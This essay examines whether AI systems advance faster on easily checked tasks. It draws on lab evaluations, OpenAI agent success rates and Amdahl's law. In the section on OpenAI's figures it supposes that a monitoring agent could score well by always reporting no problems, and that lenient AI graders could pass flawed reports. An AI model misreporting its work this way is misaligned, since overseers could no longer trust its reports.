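Easy checks also help a model after training, while it works on a task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AIs can keep trying on easily checked software tasks until the result is right, whereas on many other tasks they make mistakes they have trouble recognizing. Suppose a task has 500 steps and a model gets each one wrong 1% of the time. It would finish with no errors left 0.7% of the time if it never noticed its mistakes, but 95% of the time if tests let it find and fix 99% of them.

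Software could therefore advance faster than other fields even if training on checkable tasks gave models no special skill at them. If checkable fields advance first, that is evidence that checks matter, but we can't tell from it how much of the benefit comes from training.

### One curve or two

In June 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that hard-to-verify tasks follow a lower curve than easily verified ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* seems to disagree, reporting that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, has "followed the same curve".

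The two views conflict only if models are improving more slowly at hard-to-check tasks, as well as being worse at them. Suppose models can handle checkable tasks 30 times as long as hard-to-check ones, and both lengths double every 3.6 months. Models then stay about a year and a half behind on hard-to-check tasks. If the length of the hard-to-check tasks they can handle doubles every 7.2 months instead, the ratio between the two lengths grows from 30 to about 95 in a year.

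Anthropic's main evidence comes from programming sessions. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic calls a task open-ended when it has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. The answer to such a task can still be easy to check. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The flag was hard to find, but the answer was easy to check by changing the setting and seeing whether the jobs still crashed.

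A Claude model also graded the sessions. It counted a session as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections, so a mistake the user overlooked could pass.

Anthropic also gave agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

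The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and defined the score. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score, and experts rejected both of their papers. This contrast fits the idea that agents do worse without a check, though the two studies also used different models and questions.

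A third test comes closer to measuring judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and the newer Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. When the researcher's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it wasn't simply favoring AI.

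The 13-point gain is only about twice its standard error if the two results are independent. It suggests that research judgment is improving, but it was measured at moments when people had chosen badly. By contrast, Claude's average speedup on a programming test with a timer and fixed correctness checks rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup.

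### Transfer in a controlled experiment

Company figures can't isolate transfer between fields, because each new model differs from the last in many ways. Huan and colleagues (2025) tested transfer more directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other domains, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general ability.

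Training on mathematics can therefore improve performance in other fields, depending on the training method. In the same study, most existing models that had become good at mathematics showed little gain elsewhere. The tests outside mathematics were also scored automatically, so they don't show how much models improve at work that needs expert judgment.

### The growing chasm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This is the version of Ord's view that conflicts with Anthropic's. They support it with the two rejected papers from the shadow evaluations, which are evidence of a gap at one point in time. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which is necessary to find out whether the gap is growing. METR found that models were also improving at tasks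 that are hard to score.

Naam offers some evidence that AI is improving faster on benchmarks than in real work. He calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, and between June and October OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than such estimates imply. Some of the gap comes from how task length is measured, since an expert can finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses. Much of the work inside these companies is also code that engineers can test, so a lack of ways to check the work can't explain the whole gap.

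Experts who only accept or reject a piece of work may miss gradual progress. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models released over three years attempted the same research-reproduction task. Finer measurements showed a steady trend that had been visible years earlier, although the ability to do the task seemed to appear suddenly.

There are small signs that AI is starting to contribute even to proposing new ideas, which is among the hardest work to check. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes whom OpenAI's researchers credited with the main ideas behind recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one pre-training researcher credited the company's coding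 agent with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

### OpenAI's agents are better at reports than at serving code

OpenAI's internal figures are hard to reconcile with a simple version of verifier's law. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for three broad categories of work between August and October 2026. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds two narrower kinds of task to the three that OpenAI highlights in its post.

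| Work | Success rate | How a failure might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Someone finds a problem the agent missed |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | The advice doesn't work |
| Communication (category) | 69% | A reader notices a mistake |
| Analysis (category) | 58% | Someone repeats the analysis |
| Research infrastructure (category) | 43% | The code fails a test or crashes |
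| Launching training runs | 35% | The run doesn't start |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | Good solutions fail, or bad ones pass |
| Inference and serving code | 25% | The code crashes or runs slowly |

The agents do far better at communication than at inference and serving code, even though engineers can test and time the code and no program can decide whether a report is clear and accurate.

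The grading may be part of the explanation. In September, OpenAI said it used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, on tasks where it could find a ground-truth outcome. It left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. According to Naam, the November figures use an updated method.

A grader of this kind could easily be more lenient about reports than about code, because a misleading sentence may not leave a clear record the way a crash does. Suppose the grader catches every failure in infrastructure work, where the success rate is 43%. If agents were really no better at communication, the grader would have to miss 46% of communication failures to produce the reported success rate of 69%. To explain the whole difference between communication and serving code, it would have to miss 59% of them.

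Leaving out uncertain cases could matter as much. Suppose that 40 of 100 communication tasks clearly succeed, 18 clearly fail and 42 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 40/58, or 69%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 82%. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people much effort to correct.

So lenient grading could explain the difference between communication and infrastructure, but only if it is very lenient. It doesn't obviously explain the difference between monitoring training runs and launching them, since people eventually notice most failures of either kind. Monitoring may simply be easier. If nothing goes wrong in 70% of runs, an agent that always reports no problems will be right 70% of the time.

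The success rates also don't adjust for other differences between the tasks. Testing serving code under realistic load may require many expensive chips, so checking it may not be cheap. According to Infobae, OpenAI also warns that part of the agents' improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

Even if the rates are accurate, they measure how good the agents are, while verifier's law is about how easily training improves them. Models may write good reports because their pre-training data included billions of pages of prose. A more relevant measure would be how much the agents improved at each kind of work during the year, on a fixed set of tasks.

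### Data, money and attention

Software is easy to check, but it also has enormous amounts of public code, many paying customers, and developers who use the tools themselves. Any of these advantages could explain its rapid progress. Fields that have some of them but not others are more useful for testing whether easy checking predicts progress.

The amount of training data also matters. AlphaProof did much worse in combinatorics than in algebra, although the same kernel checked proofs in both, and fewer of its combinatorics practice problems had been translated correctly. Data may also explain OpenAI's figures better than ease of checking does, since the internet is full of reports and explanations, while the code that serves OpenAI's models is mostly private. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero became much better at competition mathematics in a training run that used stored answers but no worked solutions.

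Commercial value is a worse explanation than ease of checking. Claude helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which earns almost nothing directly, while drug trials still take years even though a successful drug can earn billions of dollars. OpenAI's agents also do badly at writing serving code, although better code would save the company money on every answer it sells.

Attention from the laboratories can explain the progress in mathematics, since OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. But the laboratories may have picked mathematics partly because a computer can confirm a proof within hours. If so, comparing fields can't fully separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of attention.

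Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of AI's recent acceleration. That growth could explain why AI as a whole is improving faster, but not why some fields are ahead, unless most of the money went to those fields.

### Progress is measured where measuring is cheap

Benchmark designers must be able to score every model that takes the test, so they tend to choose tasks that are easy to check. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks. A workplace task often depends on other people, its goal can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

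Benchmarks made up mostly of checkable tasks make overall progress look faster than it is if AI is improving more slowly on hard-to-check work. Suppose that over a year AI improves by 40 points on checkable tasks and by 10 on all others, and that real work is split evenly between the two. The average gain across real work is 25 points, but a benchmark with 90% checkable tasks would show a gain of 37.

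It also makes the lag hard to detect. If the other tasks had improved by 40 points too, the benchmark would show a gain of 40, only slightly more than 37. Anthropic's statement about every capability it can measure has the same limitation, because the dispute is about the capabilities it can't measure.

People may also call a task hard to check partly because models are bad at it. In the experiment with 12 models, the earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. Someone who later sees that models do poorly on "hard-to-check" tasks may therefore mistake an effect of poor performance for its cause.

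### Projects contain both kinds of work

The fourth claim, that fields differ in how easy their results are to check, is true on average, but ease of checking also varies widely within each field. When biologists count cells in images, a program can score the counts against labelled examples, but it can't score their choice of which disease to study this way. In mathematics, a proof assistant's kernel can check proofs but not the choice of concepts.

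The mix determines how much a project gains. If a fraction f of its time is checkable work and AI makes that part s times faster, the whole project runs

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. This is known as Amdahl's law, after a rule about the speed of computers. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 60 of them checkable, and AI makes those ten times faster. They now take six hours, the other 40 are unchanged, and the project runs 100/46, or about 2.2, times faster. Even if the checkable work took no time at all, the project would run only 2.5 times faster. A project that is 95% checkable would run 6.9 times faster with the same tenfold improvement, and one that is 20% checkable would run 1.2 times faster.

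In the 60% example, the work that AI didn't speed up now takes 87% of the time. OpenAI expects this effect in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the important bottlenecks. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Review time can also grow, which the formula doesn't account for. If ten of the 40 unchanged hours were spent on review, and agents now produce three versions of everything for people to compare, the project takes 6 + 30 + 30 = 66 hours, which is only 1.5 times faster than without AI.

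The formula can also understate the benefit, because people change what they work on. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so the company probably wouldn't have done it otherwise. The slow part of a project can sometimes be sped up too. Kapoor and colleagues argue that identifying clinical trials as the bottleneck for new drugs should lead people to ask how to make testing faster.

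Two laboratories in the same field can therefore gain very different amounts from the same model. Scientists have told Google that their backlog of untested hypotheses is growing, as one would expect where AI has sped up proposing ideas but not running experiments.

### Predictions that would separate the explanations

Code in a rarely used programming language is easy to check if the language has a good compiler and thorough tests, but models have little public code to learn from. If ease of checking matters most, a modest amount of reinforcement learning should make models nearly as good at the language as they are at Python. They should stay far behind until people write much more code in it if data matters most.

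Renewed progress in pre-training provides another test. If reinforcement learning caused most of the unevenness, the gap between checkable and hard-to-check work should grow more slowly, or shrink, as pre-training contributes a larger share of the gains. The test would require experts to grade work on a fixed set of hard-to-check tasks, giving partial credit and not knowing which model did the work.

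OpenAI could test the lenient-grading explanation fairly cheaply by having experts regrade a random sample of a few hundred communication and infrastructure tasks, including those with uncertain outcomes. If the rate for communication fell from 69% to around 43% and the rate for infrastructure hardly changed, lenient grading would explain much of the puzzle in the table.

AI should also advance at different rates on different kinds of hard-to-check tasks. The essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A reader's comment predicts that AI will automate tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the other hard-to-verify kinds. If the difficulty of checking holds AI back, cheaper laboratory tests should bring quick gains in chemistry, while research plans whose quality experts dispute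 should improve much less, however much anyone spends on grading them. If the attention of AI laboratories matters more, AI should advance in whichever of the two they pursue.
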